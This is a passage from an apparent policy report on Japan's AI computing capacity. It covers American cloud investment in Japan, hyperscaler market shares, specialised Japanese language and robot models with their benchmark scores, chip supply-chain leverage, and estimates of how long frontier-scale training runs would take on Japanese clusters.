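None of the four big cloud companies has said how many GPUs its investment will buy, and the totals cover much more than GPUs. Amazon (2024) describes its ¥2.26 trillion plan, which averages about ¥450 billion a year, as spending on cloud infrastructure of every kind in Tokyo and Osaka. *アマゾンが2025年に1.5兆円以上を日本に投資、インフラ整備・運営やサービス・技術開発など* (山川, 2026) gives a figure for the whole company that is more than three times as large, over ¥1.5 trillion in 2025 alone, but it includes warehouses and deliveries. Japan also shares Amazon's investment with its neighbours, as the company plans to spend over $40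 billion on cloud and AI infrastructure in 14 Asia-Pacific economies outside the United States from 2025 to 2028.

Microsoft's $10 billion has to cover computing, cybersecurity work, and training for a million engineers and other workers. The company will also expand its own data centres in Japan, according to Jiji Press's *Microsoft to Invest Record 10 B. Dlrs in Japan*. The Dell, Apollo and JERA partners expect AI sites to cost $35 billion to $45 billion per gigawatt, according to TechRadar's *‘The keyword is speed to power’*. Even if Microsoft spent the whole $10 billion at that price, it would get 220 to 290 megawatts by 2029, less than a third of the power of Colossus 2 in Memphis today.

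Oracle (2024) said its money would also pay for more support staff in Japan. By July 2026 it had 16 cloud regions there and planned four more, according to 吳 (2026), in *日本甲骨文擘劃 2027 年度 AI 戰略 深耕通信金融等四大產業*, though that count seems to include regions that Japanese partners run. Google spent part of its $730 million on its first Japanese data centre, in Inzai near Tokyo, and part on an undersea cable to Canada. In 2024 it promised another $1 billion for two cables that will link the United States with Japan and several Pacific islands, according to Silicon UK's *Google To Spend $1 Billion On Two Subsea Cables To Japan*.

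The projects from late 2026 are larger, and their backers state their size in megawatts. NTT Data is in final talks to build a data centre in Osaka for Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, according to CNA's *NTT Data in final talks to build Anthropic's first data centre*. The two companies hope to sign by the end of March 2027. Allowing for cooling, a 500-megawatt site with the same chips as Stargate Abilene in Texas would hold about 440,000 to 520,000 H100-equivalents. That is more than ten times what Japan's domestic operators have now, and well over twice the size of Noetra's planned system. The servers could raise the total cost to several trillion yen, according to 오's *앤스로픽, NTT와 오사카에 日 최대 규모 데이터센터 건설 추진*, and the site may need fuel cells until it has a full grid connection.

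JERA, Japan's largest power generator, plans its 400-megawatt site with the computer maker Dell and the investment firm Apollo, and would supply it with electricity from outside the national grid. AirTrunk, an Australian company backed by the American firm Blackstone, announced its expansion on 4 December 2026. It plans more than 360 megawatts around Tokyo and more than 130 in Osaka, with the rest elsewhere in Japan, according to The Business Times' *AirTrunk plans about US$20 billion for Japan data centre build-out*. Together with the Osaka site, these projects come to about 1.8 gigawatts, compared with the 1.7 or so that all of Japan's data centres now use.

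For now, Japanese customers can therefore rent American cloud capacity only from the existing regions. The large sites will open in 2028 or 2029 at the earliest, around the same time as Noetra's.

American companies that build data centres in Japan may also face a new American tax. On 20 November 2026 President Trump threatened "a tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centres abroad. *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas* (Mollman, 2026) reports that he gave no details, had not yet told officials about the idea, and said that the government would not allow a planned site in Finland. It is unclear how the government would enforce such a tax, according to WFTV's *Trump seeks to penalize US companies that build AI data centers abroad*. The tax would make American GPUs in Japan more expensive, but Japanese customers could still use models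 that run in the United States. Talks have continued since the threat. A week later Nikkei reported that JERA was discussing sites near its Tokyo-area power plants with Anthropic, Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, according to The Straits Times' *Japan's JERA enters talks with Anthropic, Meta to build data centres*.

### What hyperscalers' 58.9% share measures

Hyperscalers accounted for 58.9% of spending on AI servers and storage in Japan in 2025, up from 39.8% in 2022, according to IDC's *Japan’s AI Infrastructure Market Is Heading for ¥1 Trillion* (2026). The figure excludes spending on buildings and electricity, and it does not measure hyperscalers' share of the GPUs operating in Japan or of cloud service fees. IDC does not name the hyperscalers, but in Japan they are almost certainly mostly American.

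Hyperscalers spent about ¥395 billion ($2.5 billion) of the market's ¥670 billion total in 2025. Other service providers, including the Japanese telecoms companies and the subsidised clouds, had 31.6%, almost exactly their share in 2022. The hyperscalers' 19-point gain came from companies that buy their own equipment, whose share fell from about 28% to 9.4% even though their spending more than doubled.

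These shares allow an estimate of how many American-owned GPUs are in Japan. Hyperscalers spent about 1.25 times as much as the other providers in 2022 and 1.9 times as much in 2025. Japan's domestic operators have about 40,000 H100-equivalents. If the spending ratio stayed between those two values and hyperscalers paid similar prices, they would have 50,000 to 75,000 in Japan. Counting GPUs by location, the American lead would then be about 125 to 160 to 1, somewhat above the working figure of 100 to 1. Companies such as Google and Amazon, which design their own chips, probably pay less for the same speed, which would bring the estimate closer to 100 to 1.

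IDC expects the market to grow by only about 7% a year, to almost ¥1 trillion in 2030. That is hard to reconcile with the Osaka plan, since the servers for that site alone could cost more than ¥1 trillion. Either the companies will build much less than they have announced, or IDC's forecast is already out of date.

### Whether users need GPUs in Japan

The white paper's figure for Germany is good evidence that people can adopt AI without much domestic computing capacity. Germany is as marginal as Japan in the census of large AI clusters, yet Germans were more than twice as likely as Japanese to report using AI. So a shortage of GPUs at home is unlikely to be the main reason for Japan's low rate of AI use.

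Companies don't seem to need their own GPUs either. IDC finds that most large Japanese companies use AI through online services. In the survey behind IDC's *Inference to Overtake Training by 2027* (2026), companies plan to run inference mostly on public clouds, with private systems making up 20% to 30% of the infrastructure. Only 22% of the organisations use their internal data for AI on a large scale. Those that do intend to use more private infrastructure, partly to keep control of the data and because costs are easier to predict. So location is likely to matter more as Japanese companies get better at using AI.

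Some companies already want their systems in Japan, and they often choose American software to run them. Oracle's Alloy, for example, lets a Japanese company run Oracle's cloud under its own name. Fujitsu, NTT Data, Nomura Research Institute and SoftBank all use it, according to マイナビニュース's *「AIだけでは使えない」 日本オラクル、分散クラウドと“経営OS”を提示* (2026). SoftBank offers its Japanese Sarashina models on an Alloy cloud. Hironobu Tamba, then a SoftBank executive and now the head of Noetra, presented the service at an Oracle event in April 2026 and said it lets companies use AI without sending confidential data outside.

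The agricultural insurer Zenkyoren has adopted a Fujitsu cloud built on Alloy for information systems that about 45,000 people use every day (Fujitsu, 2026). Other companies buy directly from American providers. Asahi Group, Marubeni and Nomura Holdings are customers of Amazon's generative AI services (Cyprus Mail, 2024). These companies bought what suited them, as most of the country probably will, and have not said that Japan should give up on its own models.

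### Distance, queues and prices

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so a signal takes about a tenth of a second to travel from Tokyo to the American west coast and back. The round trip to Texas takes perhaps 0.15 seconds. Nobody would notice that delay in a chatbot answer that takes several seconds to write, but an AI agent that sent 200 requests across the Pacific, one after another, would lose about half a minute. The delay also matters more in live voice conversation, because people notice short pauses.

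A robot that corrects its movements a hundred times a second has only ten milliseconds for each correction. A signal's round trip to a data centre 500 kilometres away would take half of that, so the robot needs its own chip whether the data centre is in Osaka or Texas. Training can tolerate almost any delay, though a developer with a petabyte of factory video would need more than nine days to send it over a 10-gigabit-per-second line.

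The scarcity of American capacity is a bigger worry than its distance from Japan. *顧客企業のビジネスを動かす「基幹系AI」を実現する 日本オラクルの2027年度戦略* (大塚, 2026) reports that Oracle had $638 billion of unfulfilled contracts at the end of its 2026 financial year, 4.6 times as much as a year earlier. Oracle expected to turn only about a third of this into revenue within three years. Large AI developers have evidently reserved capacity far ahead, and a Japanese start-up has to compete with them for the rest. Local opposition is also delaying data centres in the United States. About three-quarters of voters in this year's election opposed a new one in their community, according to a poll that WFTV reported.

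Rents could rise a lot before occasional users would do better to buy GPUs. In the example of 480 GPUs for three months, the rent would have to rise more than fivefold to exceed the cost of buying them. For a developer with constant work, a doubling of rents would mean that renting matched the purchase price after eight months instead of 16, so a long shortage would hurt the most serious Japanese developers first.

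For now, demand in Japan is weaker than in the United States, as 大塚 notes, and Sakura Internet is still looking for customers for its GPUs. A Japanese developer who can't get American capacity could probably find a few hundred GPUs at home, but not tens of thousands.

### The fear of dependence

Those who want Japan to build its own capacity reply that today's low prices and good service may not last. Sugita cites a pessimistic scenario by young officials at the economy ministry, METI, in which Japan's digital deficit grows from ¥7 trillion to ¥45 trillion by 2035. They can also point to Trump's threat to change the terms for American data centres in allied countries, which he made before telling any officials. Washington's legal power over chips and cloud services adds to the concern.

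Japan is mixing the two approaches. IDC uses the term "Semi-Sovereign AI" for arrangements such as Microsoft's plan to offer SoftBank's GPUs through Azure. Prime Minister Takaichi welcomed that plan as a way to safeguard control over data. In a dispute, SoftBank would keep its machines, but customers who had built their systems around Azure would have to rebuild them.

Oracle is also the front-runner to build Japan a cloud with no internet connection, according to *Oracle leads race to build Japan an air-gapped cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026), and Washington is pressing Tokyo to strengthen its defences against Chinese hacking. Nobody could switch off such a system from abroad, but Japan would still need Oracle for updates and spare parts.

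## The case for specialising instead of matching scale

Japan could also concentrate its limited computing on fields where a smaller model is enough, or where it has something American developers lack. Atsushi Sumikawa, writing in Asia Times, thinks Japan's success may depend on choosing which areas to invest in at home and which kinds of foreign dependence to accept. Supporters of specialising usually propose models for robots and factories, models for the Japanese language and particular professions, or scientific computing. Some also hope that Japan's strength in chipmaking materials and equipment will help it secure chips.

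### Robots and factories

Like Noetra's supporters, advocates of physical AI base their argument mainly on industrial data. Any developer in California can copy the public web, but would need the owner's permission to copy the control logs of a Japanese machine-tool factory.

Those logs are seldom ready to use. A record of a machine's vibrations is of little use for training a model until someone has matched it to what the machine was doing and whether the part came out right. In May 2026 the economy ministry therefore chose nine one-year projects to make manufacturing and other data "AI-ready", according to METI's *Selection of Nine R&D Themes* (2026). It also chose two projects of up to three years on models that directly control drones, ships and vehicles on public roads. The projects are too new to have results, so the case for physical AI still depends on the argument about data.

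How much computing this route saves depends on whether a developer starts from an existing general model. Robot models usually begin as general models that can recognise objects and follow instructions. The developer then trains them further on recordings that pair camera images with a robot's movements. This second stage needs far less computing because there are far fewer robot recordings than there is data on the web. A company that takes its general model from Nvidia, as Fanuc and Yaskawa plan to, can specialise with a modest number of GPUs. Noetra needs 27,500 GPUs because it wants to do both stages in Japan.

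The finished model also has to be small, because a fast-moving robot's onboard chip can't run a very large one. This reduces the American advantage when the model is in use, but doesn't remove it, since a company with a very large model can use it to train a small one.

### GENIAC and the move to smaller models

Under GENIAC, METI and NEDO help Japanese developers find GPUs and subsidise part of the cost. The programme started in February 2024. Its first three rounds ended in August 2024, April 2025 and March 2026, and METI opened the fourth with *Selection of 16 New Projects to support the development of AI Models* (2026). The first two rounds supported 30 projects.

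Many of these projects are narrow. METI's *List of developers selected for the computational resource support program* for the second round includes models for pharmaceutical work, the anime industry, reading irregular paper forms and live Japanese speech, none of which needs the world's largest cluster.

Preferred Networks is one firm that made this change. In the first round, it built a general model with 100 billion parameters. In the second, it aimed to match that quality with 8 billion parameters and answer requests at less than a tenth of the cost, according to GENIAC's *Challengers Taking on Generative AI to Shape the Future* (2025).

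The company's *PLaMo 2 Technical Report* (2025) explains the method. Good Japanese text is scarce, so the company used its 100-billion-parameter model to produce more by translating English sources and paraphrasing the Japanese Wikipedia. It trained a small model first and used it as the starting point for a larger one, which reduced the computation the larger run needed. It then cut the less important parts out of a 31-billion-parameter model, leaving 8 billion parameters, and retrained the reduced model to imitate the bigger one's predictions. To save memory, it kept only the 128 most likely next tokens from each prediction, out of a vocabulary of 100,000.

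In NEDO's result sheet, the company's 8-billion-parameter model beats its earlier 100-billion-parameter one, scoring 0.63 against 0.57 on a Japanese test of general knowledge and 7.0 against 6.4 on a test of conversation. The sheet also lists 0.70 for writing code, but the model had the help of a debugger. Without one, the company's 8-billion-parameter models score 0.37 to 0.46, according to the technical report, against 0.60 for Qwen3-8B, a model of similar size from the Chinese company Alibaba.

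### How much computing Japanese language models used

Some Japanese developers train models from scratch, starting with random parameters and trillions of tokens of text. Others spend much less by taking a foreign open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) and training it further on Japanese text.

The table shows the estimated computing needed to train four models, based on their published sizes and token counts. Training takes about six FLOP per parameter per token. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, so only those count. The last column assumes that training uses all of ABCI 3.0, the public AI supercomputer, at 40% of its peak 16-bit speed.

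| Model | Origin | Parameters | Tokens | Estimated FLOP | Time on ABCI 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-jp-3 172B (December 2024) | from scratch | 172 billion | 2.1 trillion | 2.2 × 10^24 | 10 days |
| LLM-jp-4 8B (April 2026) | from scratch | 8.6 billion | 11.7 trillion | 6.0 × 10^23 | 2.8 days |
| LLM-jp-4 32B-A3B (April 2026) | from scratch | 32 billion, 3.8 billion active | 11.7 trillion | 2.7 × 10^23 | 1.2 days |
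| Qwen3 Swallow 32B (February 2026) | adapted from Alibaba's Qwen3 | 32 billion | 0.2 trillion | 3.8 × 10^22 | 4 hours |

The estimates leave out experiments and the later stages of training, and ABCI has many users, so the real projects will have taken far longer. Still, the final runs were small. In three months, Noetra's planned machine could do about 950 times as much calculation as LLM-jp-4 8B needed.

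Japan's National Institute of Informatics (NII) leads LLM-jp, an open community of more than 2,600 researchers and engineers. The project began training the 172-billion-parameter model with GENIAC's support and used ABCI 3.0 for LLM-jp-4. It builds models partly because a widely used collection of web text is only 1.4% Japanese, as NII's director, Sadao Kurohashi, reported in slides for the institute (2025). The collection behind LLM-jp-4 is also mostly English. According to NII's *Release of New Japanese LLMs*, it has 17.8 trillion English tokens and 700 billion Japanese ones, or under 4% Japanese, though NII did not sample every part equally.

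The Institute of Science Tokyo and AIST developed the Swallow models using ABCI 3.0 and the institute's own supercomputer, TSUBAME4.0. They have also adapted OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models, according to an ABCI project summary.

NII plans a larger model, with 332 billion parameters, 31 billion of them active, by March 2027. NICT, the government's communications research institute, has already trained a 208-billion-parameter Japanese model from scratch on ABCI 3.0. It prepared 12 terabytes of Japanese text for that model and has since collected 44 terabytes from 70 billion web pages, according to ABCI. Few foreign developers are likely to have put that much effort into Japanese text.

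### How the models score

The first four rows below come from the *PLaMo 2 Technical Report* and compare models before any conversational training. The last row comes from NII, which used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 as the judge.

| Japanese test | Trained from scratch in Japan | Adapted in Japan | Foreign models |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (JMMLU), 7 to 9 billion parameters | PLaMo 2.1 8B 0.635, Sarashina2-7B 0.400 | Llama 3.1 Swallow 8B 0.600 | Qwen3-8B 0.714 |
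| Writing (pfgen-bench), 7 to 9 billion | PLaMo 2.1 8B 0.725, Sarashina2-7B 0.646 | Llama 3.1 Swallow 8B 0.702 | Qwen3-8B 0.560 |
| General knowledge (JMMLU), 31 to 33 billion | PLaMo 2 31B 0.672 | ABEJA's Qwen2.5-32B 0.802 | Qwen2.5-32B 0.786 |
| Writing (pfgen-bench), 31 to 33 billion | PLaMo 2 31B 0.817 | ABEJA's Qwen2.5-32B 0.774 | Qwen2.5-32B 0.587 |
| Conversation (Japanese MT-Bench, out of 10) | LLM-jp-4 8B 7.54, LLM-jp-4 32B-A3B 7.82 | | GPT-4o 7.29, gpt-oss-20b 7.33, Qwen3-8B 7.14 |

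SoftBank's Sarashina2-7B dates from 2024 and is the oldest Japanese model here.

The Japanese models write better Japanese, and the Chinese ones know more, even when the questions are in Japanese. Preferred Networks thinks the Chinese models know more because most general knowledge doesn't depend on language, so a model that learned it in English or Chinese can use it in Japanese. But its own 8-billion-parameter model beat Qwen3-8B on questions about Japanese idioms, civics, geography and history. Preferred Networks developed the writing test, which may favour its models a little.

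The models that Japanese firms adapted do well on tests of both writing and general knowledge. The model from ABEJA, a Tokyo AI company, scores 19 points higher in writing than the Alibaba model it started from and no lower in general knowledge. It scores 4 points below PLaMo 2 31B in writing but 13 points above it in knowledge. Adapting an existing model looks like the better choice for a developer who only wants a good Japanese model and has few GPUs.

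LLM-jp-4 beat GPT-4o at conversation, but OpenAI had released GPT-4o almost two years earlier. On a wider set of 42 tests, NII found that its models only roughly matched two small models, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-8B, in Japanese. According to NII, the project's earlier 172-billion-parameter model beat GPT-3.5 on Japanese tests in December 2024, about two years after ChatGPT launched with GPT-3.5. So NII seems to have stayed roughly two years behind OpenAI's general models on Japanese tests, while the newer run used less than a third as much computation as the earlier one.

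The project's model for images and text, LLM-jp-4-VL 9B, did better for its size. The project trained it on about a tenth as many tokens as Alibaba used for Qwen3-VL in the stage that teaches a model to handle images. The two models did equally well on average in Japanese tasks, and the Japanese model was particularly good at questions about Japanese culture and common sense (ABCI).

### Sector models and the government's trial

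Preferred Networks released PLaMo 3.0 Prime in June 2026, building on models of up to 31 billion parameters that it had trained from scratch with NICT on ABCI 3.0. According to *I tried PLaMo 3.0 Prime* (Morishige, 2026), the company says the model matches or exceeds similarly priced models, including GPT-5.4 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, in following instructions, conversation, using software tools and medicine. The company also reports top scores on Japanese medical and legal tests.

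Morishige, an engineer, tried the model for a day but didn't rerun those tests. When he asked for a short program, the fast mode took 27 seconds and produced code that would have crashed at the start. The slower reasoning mode took 91 seconds and avoided the mistake. The model costs ¥250 per million output tokens.

NTT offers companies something similar with tsuzumi 2. It built the model from scratch to run on a single GPU, so that a hospital or a bank can keep it on its own premises.

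The Japanese government already uses one specialised model. The Digital Agency announced in *Launch of PLaMo Translate for Use in the Government AI Project "Gennai"* that its staff would get a translation model from Preferred Networks, and that other ministries would follow from 2026.

The Digital Agency planned a wider trial from September to November 2026, in which it would put tsuzumi 2, Fujitsu's Takane 32B and PLaMo 2.0 Prime into the chat tool it is piloting for 180,000 government employees. Staff would see answers from two models without knowing which was which, and choose the better one. The agency would use the results in deciding what to buy. eWeek's *Japan Tests Domestic LLMs Against Claude and Amazon Nova* reports that the foreign models in the comparison include Claude and Amazon's Nova, and that the agency hasn't published the number of comparisons or the mix of tasks. The trial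 could still be the most useful test so far, because the judges are people doing their ordinary work. But they may prefer the better-written answer to the more accurate one, and the Japanese models' strength is in writing.

### Computing for science

Science looks like a natural speciality for Japan, which has built leading supercomputers for decades. RIKEN, which runs the Fugaku supercomputer, puts Japan second in the world by both the number and the performance of its supercomputers. The ranking is presumably the TOP500, which Chinese operators have mostly stopped entering.

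Small models are also useful to scientists. A climate or materials simulation may take days on a supercomputer, but researchers can run it many times, train a model on the results, and use that model to get approximate answers in seconds. The model needs far less computing than a frontier language model, and the hard part is having good simulations to train it on.

RIKEN is developing FugakuNEXT with Fujitsu and Nvidia, and the machine should begin operating around 2030. Fujitsu will supply the general-purpose processor, Monaka-X, and Nvidia will supply a future generation of GPUs. In the meantime, RIKEN plans to connect many GPUs to Fugaku.

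RIKEN describes FugakuNEXT as aiming for "zettascale" computing, or a thousand exaFLOP/s, almost certainly measured in low-precision AI arithmetic. If it means 8-bit speed, the machine would equal about 505,000 H100s, or half that if the figure includes the gain from skipping zeros. That is between a quarter and a half of what Colossus 2 in Memphis has today, so FugakuNEXT would be large by Japanese standards but medium-sized by American standards well before it opened.

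Cooperation with the United States could add to this. On 27 January 2026 Japan's science ministry and the US Department of Energy signed a statement of intent to work together on AI and high-performance computing. Japan will link its efforts with the Genesis Mission, which President Trump ordered in November 2025. The mission joins the department's supercomputers, laboratories and data in one platform and aims to double the productivity of American research within ten years.

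As RIKEN summarises it, the statement covers research, training people and strengthening research infrastructure. It doesn't promise Japanese scientists a share of American machines. Japan's gains will probably depend on what it can offer in return, such as simulation software, experimental data and Fujitsu's processors.

FugakuNEXT will not make Japanese science independent of American chips either. RIKEN's March 2026 planning study for its successors proposes promoting the same combination of Fujitsu and Nvidia hardware, while also offering options that don't depend on one supplier. One candidate is MN-Core, a family of AI chips designed by Preferred Networks. The plan is to keep testing such chips, with ordinary GPUs expected to do the main work for now.

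### Wafers, equipment and Rapidus

Japan has a much bigger share of the industries that supply chipmakers than of AI computing.

| Part of the supply chain | Japan's share of the world market |
|---|---|
| Silicon wafers, the discs on which factories make chips | about 51% (Shin-Etsu 29.4%, Sumco 21.9%) |
| Chipmaking equipment | 29%, second to the United States |
| Finished chips | under 10% in 2023, over 50% in the late 1980s |

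Japanese firms hold an even stronger position in some niches. Tokyo Electron, for example, dominates the market for machines that develop the light-sensitive layer on wafers in the most advanced production lines. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the supply chain into 14 layers and 137 elements, and finds that Japanese firms are present in many layers but in only a few elements of each.

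Rapidus, founded in 2022, is Japan's attempt to make advanced chips again. Toyota and SoftBank are among its backers, and the government owns 40%. Rapidus made trial chips with a 2-nanometre process in July 2025, using technology from IBM, and plans volume production for late 2027. TSMC and Samsung planned to start volume production of 2-nanometre chips at the end of 2025, so Rapidus will be about two years behind if it keeps to its schedule. Fujitsu and the AI chip designer Tenstorrent are possible customers.

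The state has committed about ¥2.35 trillion to Rapidus, more than twice what FRONTia may receive over five years. Rapidus will need about ¥5 trillion in total before it starts volume production.

Rapidus would probably have enough capacity to supply Japan with GPUs. It plans to start 25,000 wafers a month, and at about 60 H100-sized chips per wafer, that would make 1.5 million chips a month before defects, far more than Japan could use. But Nvidia would have to move orders from TSMC, or a Japanese company would have to design a GPU that developers wanted. The chips would also need high-bandwidth memory, and wafers from Japan currently go to Taiwan for final assembly. A working Rapidus would therefore give Japan one more step in the supply chain, but would not by itself give it a supply of GPUs.

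### Whether supplying chipmakers brings chips

Some people in Japan hope that the country's wafers and chipmaking machines give it bargaining power. They argue that if the world can't make GPUs without Shin-Etsu and Tokyo Electron, Japan can insist on getting its share.

There are several problems with using Japan's supply of wafers and chipmaking equipment as leverage to obtain GPUs. Japanese companies can already buy Nvidia's best chips, so access isn't what keeps Japan's total computing capacity low at present. The wafers and machines also belong to private firms that want to sell them, and Liu and Turobov stress that having a supplier's headquarters in a country doesn't by itself give the government control. Japan's government does have some legal power to restrict sales, and in 2023 it began to require export licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment, in line with American policy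 towards China. Using that power against Washington would be much harder, and a halt in wafer deliveries to TSMC would soon stop production of the GPUs that Japan wanted.

TSMC's hold on AI chip production gives Taiwan a stronger position than Japan's, yet most of the computing capacity supplied since 2022 has gone to the United States and China, because the chips go to whoever orders and pays for them.

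Japan's position probably has some value as insurance. An American government considering cutting off Japan's supply of chips would have to take into account what American and Taiwanese factories buy from Japanese suppliers. That makes a cut-off less likely, but it doesn't give Noetra more GPUs.

### Whether general models overtake specialised ones

Critics of specialising say that a large general model will eventually do the specialised task better. Their best evidence comes from language. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored close to the maximum on each of six Japanese tasks when the Swallow Project tested it in August 2025, though OpenAI hadn't built it for Japanese. The project's leaders concluded that they needed harder tests, and in May 2026 they dropped a Japanese mathematics test because too many models were getting nearly everything right (Swallow Project).

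Training in Japanese can also weaken other skills. *JOR-Bench* (2026) tests models in English and Japanese on planning and optimisation problems, such as how a factory should divide its output. Alibaba's original Qwen3-32B beat the Swallow version by an average of 13.7 points in English and 7.4 in Japanese. At 8 billion parameters, the original led by 18.7 points in English and 23.5 in Japanese. The larger Swallow model did better on one set of hard problems, by 25.6 points in Japanese. But of the two smaller models, the Chinese one is the better choice for a Japanese manufacturer doing this kind of work.

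The gains from adaptation are real but fairly small. The Swallow Project's *Qwen3 Swallow* (2026) reports improvements over the original models of 3.6 to 4.6 points on questions about Japan and, for the two larger models, 2.6 to 7.3 points in English-to-Japanese translation. The developers traced the knowledge of Japan to the extra Japanese text, not to the later reasoning training. A developer of general-purpose models could add the same kind of text if it thought the Japanese market was worth the effort.

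A company that needs a model on its own machines has a good reason to avoid GPT-5, but it can run a general open-weight model instead of a specialised one. Although general models don't know a company's private records, they can often read the relevant documents when someone asks a question. Private knowledge therefore favours specialised models mainly when it isn't in any document, such as how hard a robot should press a part into place. This makes the case for specialising stronger for factories than for language.

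Developers who adapt foreign models are better placed, because they can start again from the newest general model instead of having to beat it. The Swallow team has moved from Meta's Llama to Alibaba's Qwen3 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS, each time gaining improvements that the model's developer had already paid for. This works only while foreign companies keep publishing good weights. If they stopped, Japan would need people who can train a model from scratch, and the teams at NII, NICT and Preferred Networks would be more valuable than they appear from their models' test scores.

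## How much computing a competitive model needs

Whether Japan should build, rent or specialise depends first on how much computing a good general model takes. If it takes about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, plus several times as much for experiments, no developer can train one in Japan before Noetra's machine opens in 2028. If a follower can come close to the leading models with a tenth of that, the GPUs already in Japan are more useful than the national ratios suggest. Most of the evidence comes from American and Chinese developers of language models, and it partly supports both positions.

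### The scaling law

During training, a language model predicts the next token of a text over and over, and the training software adjusts its parameters to improve the predictions. Loss is the average size of the model's error on text that it has not seen. Researchers found that loss falls smoothly as the computing spent on training grows, along a curve of this form:

L(C) = L₀ + a × C^(−b)

Here L is the loss and C is the total training computation in FLOP. L₀ is the lowest loss that even an enormous model could reach, because text is never fully predictable. Researchers fit L₀, a and b to small runs, then use the curve to predict the loss of a large run before they pay for it.

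Because the exponent b is small, reducing the loss takes large increases in computing. If b is 0.15, for example, ten times as much computing removes 29% of the loss above the floor, and a hundred times as much removes half. Removing half of the remainder takes another hundredfold increase. The small exponent also limits how far a follower falls behind. With the same b, a developer with a tenth of the leader's computing has only 41% more loss above the floor.

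In November 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, reported the loss of the company's models on one fixed set of test data. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for the newest models. If these are natural logarithms, GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 37%, GPT-4 about 40% and the newest models about 45%. The differences are small, but GPT-3.5 could do little more than hold a fluent conversation, while the newest models have transformed parts of mathematics and cybersecurity. Pachocki stresses that nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss. METI therefore can't use a scaling law, which predicts only loss, to work out how many FLOP a model needs before it is good enough for a factory.

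### The largest training runs

American developers rarely publish the size of their training runs, so outsiders have to estimate it. The figures in this section come from Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) and Epoch AI's data on American and Chinese models.

| Model | Developer | Release | Estimated training FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | OpenAI | late 2024 | 4 × 10^25 (speculative) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek, China | January 2025 | 4 × 10^24 |
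| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 (speculative) |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot, China | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 |

There is little public data on closed models after early 2025. The computing used in the largest training runs had been growing four to five times a year, according to Epoch AI. If that growth has continued since GPT-5, a training run that ranks where GPT-5's did would now take about 4 to 6 × 10^26 FLOP.

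The hardware allows for more than that. The largest runs usually take three or four months, according to *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. The part of Colossus 2 that opened in October 2025, with 280,000 H100-equivalents, could do about 8.6 × 10^26 FLOP in three months at 40% of its peak speed. The calculations below assume 5 × 10^26 FLOP for a frontier run in late 2026, an estimate that could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three.

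Each leading developer also has far more computing than any single run needs. Epoch AI estimates these totals for December 2025:

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | 90% range | Compared with Japan's domestic operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1.25 to 2.19 million | 44 times |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1.01 to 2.55 million | 40 times |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 0.84 to 1.72 million | 30 times |
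| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 0.61 to 1.64 million | 25 times |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 0.55 to 0.70 million | 15 times |

The last column uses the estimate of 40,000 H100-equivalents for all of Japan's domestic operators. It probably understates the current US lead. OpenAI's capacity grew about 17-fold in the two years to December 2025, and in May Epoch AI thought that OpenAI and Anthropic were on course to roughly quadruple their capacity during 2026.

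### How long a run would take in Japan

The length of a training run follows from its size and from the speed of the cluster:

time = total FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP/s × utilisation)

Utilisation, the share of peak speed that the cluster delivers, is again assumed to be 40%. ABCI 3.0 has a peak of 6.22 exaFLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, so at 40% it performs about 2.5 × 10^18 FLOP per second. A run of 10^25 FLOP would take about 4 million seconds, or 47 days.

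| Size of run | ABCI 3.0 (6.22 exaFLOP/s) | CHIE-4 (about 9 exaFLOP/s) | Noetra's planned system (about 182 exaFLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP (Kimi K2 Thinking) | 20 days | 14 days | 16 hours |
| 10^25 FLOP | 47 days | 32 days | 38 hours |
| 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP (GPT-5) | 10 months | 7 months | 10 days |
| 10^26 FLOP | 1.3 years | 11 months | 16 days |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP (frontier run, late 2026) | 6.4 years | 4.4 years | 80 days |

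All three columns assume that one developer has the whole machine. A 6.4-year run would probably outlast the chips. If AIST started that run on ABCI 3.0 today, the run would end in 2033, while Noetra could start the same run in June 2028 and finish by September 2028.

The estimated speed of Noetra's system is 184,000 H100-equivalents times 0.989 petaFLOP/s, the H100's speed with 16-bit numbers when it doesn't skip zeros. The 184,000 figure comes from a comparison of 8-bit speeds, so the estimate assumes that Nvidia's Rubin chips improve on the H100 as much at 16 bits as at 8. If they improve less, the runs would take longer. If Noetra trained mostly with 8-bit numbers, the runs could take as little as half the time.

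NVIDIA's announcement (2026) gives the number of GPUs and the power in megawatts but not the computing speed. NVIDIA promises training of trillion-parameter models "as the AI factory expands", which Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and Japan's Noetra consortium to build 140MW Rubin AI factory* takes as a hint that the system will grow in stages. The last column may therefore describe the finished system rather than the one that starts operating in 2028.

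Frontier training runs will also have grown by then. If they grow four to five times a year, a run in June 2028 would take about 4 to 5.6 × 10^27 FLOP, and Noetra's finished system would need 1.7 to 2.4 years to complete it.

### Experiments, reinforcement learning and customers

The final training run is only a small part of the computing behind a model (9.6% of research spending at OpenAI, 22.6% at MiniMax). If computing is roughly proportional to spending, a developer with OpenAI's split would need about 5 × 10^27 FLOP in total to produce a model with a final run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That would take Noetra's system about 2.3 years, or almost a year with MiniMax's split. These figures are probably somewhat too high, because chips sit idle more often during experiments, but even a team that ran few experiments would need several times the 80 days in the table.

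Reinforcement learning has added another large demand for computing. After pretraining, the first stage of training, the model attempts a task such as a maths problem or a piece of code many times. A program checks the answers, and the developer adjusts the model to make the successful attempts more likely. Producing the attempts uses much of the computing in this stage.

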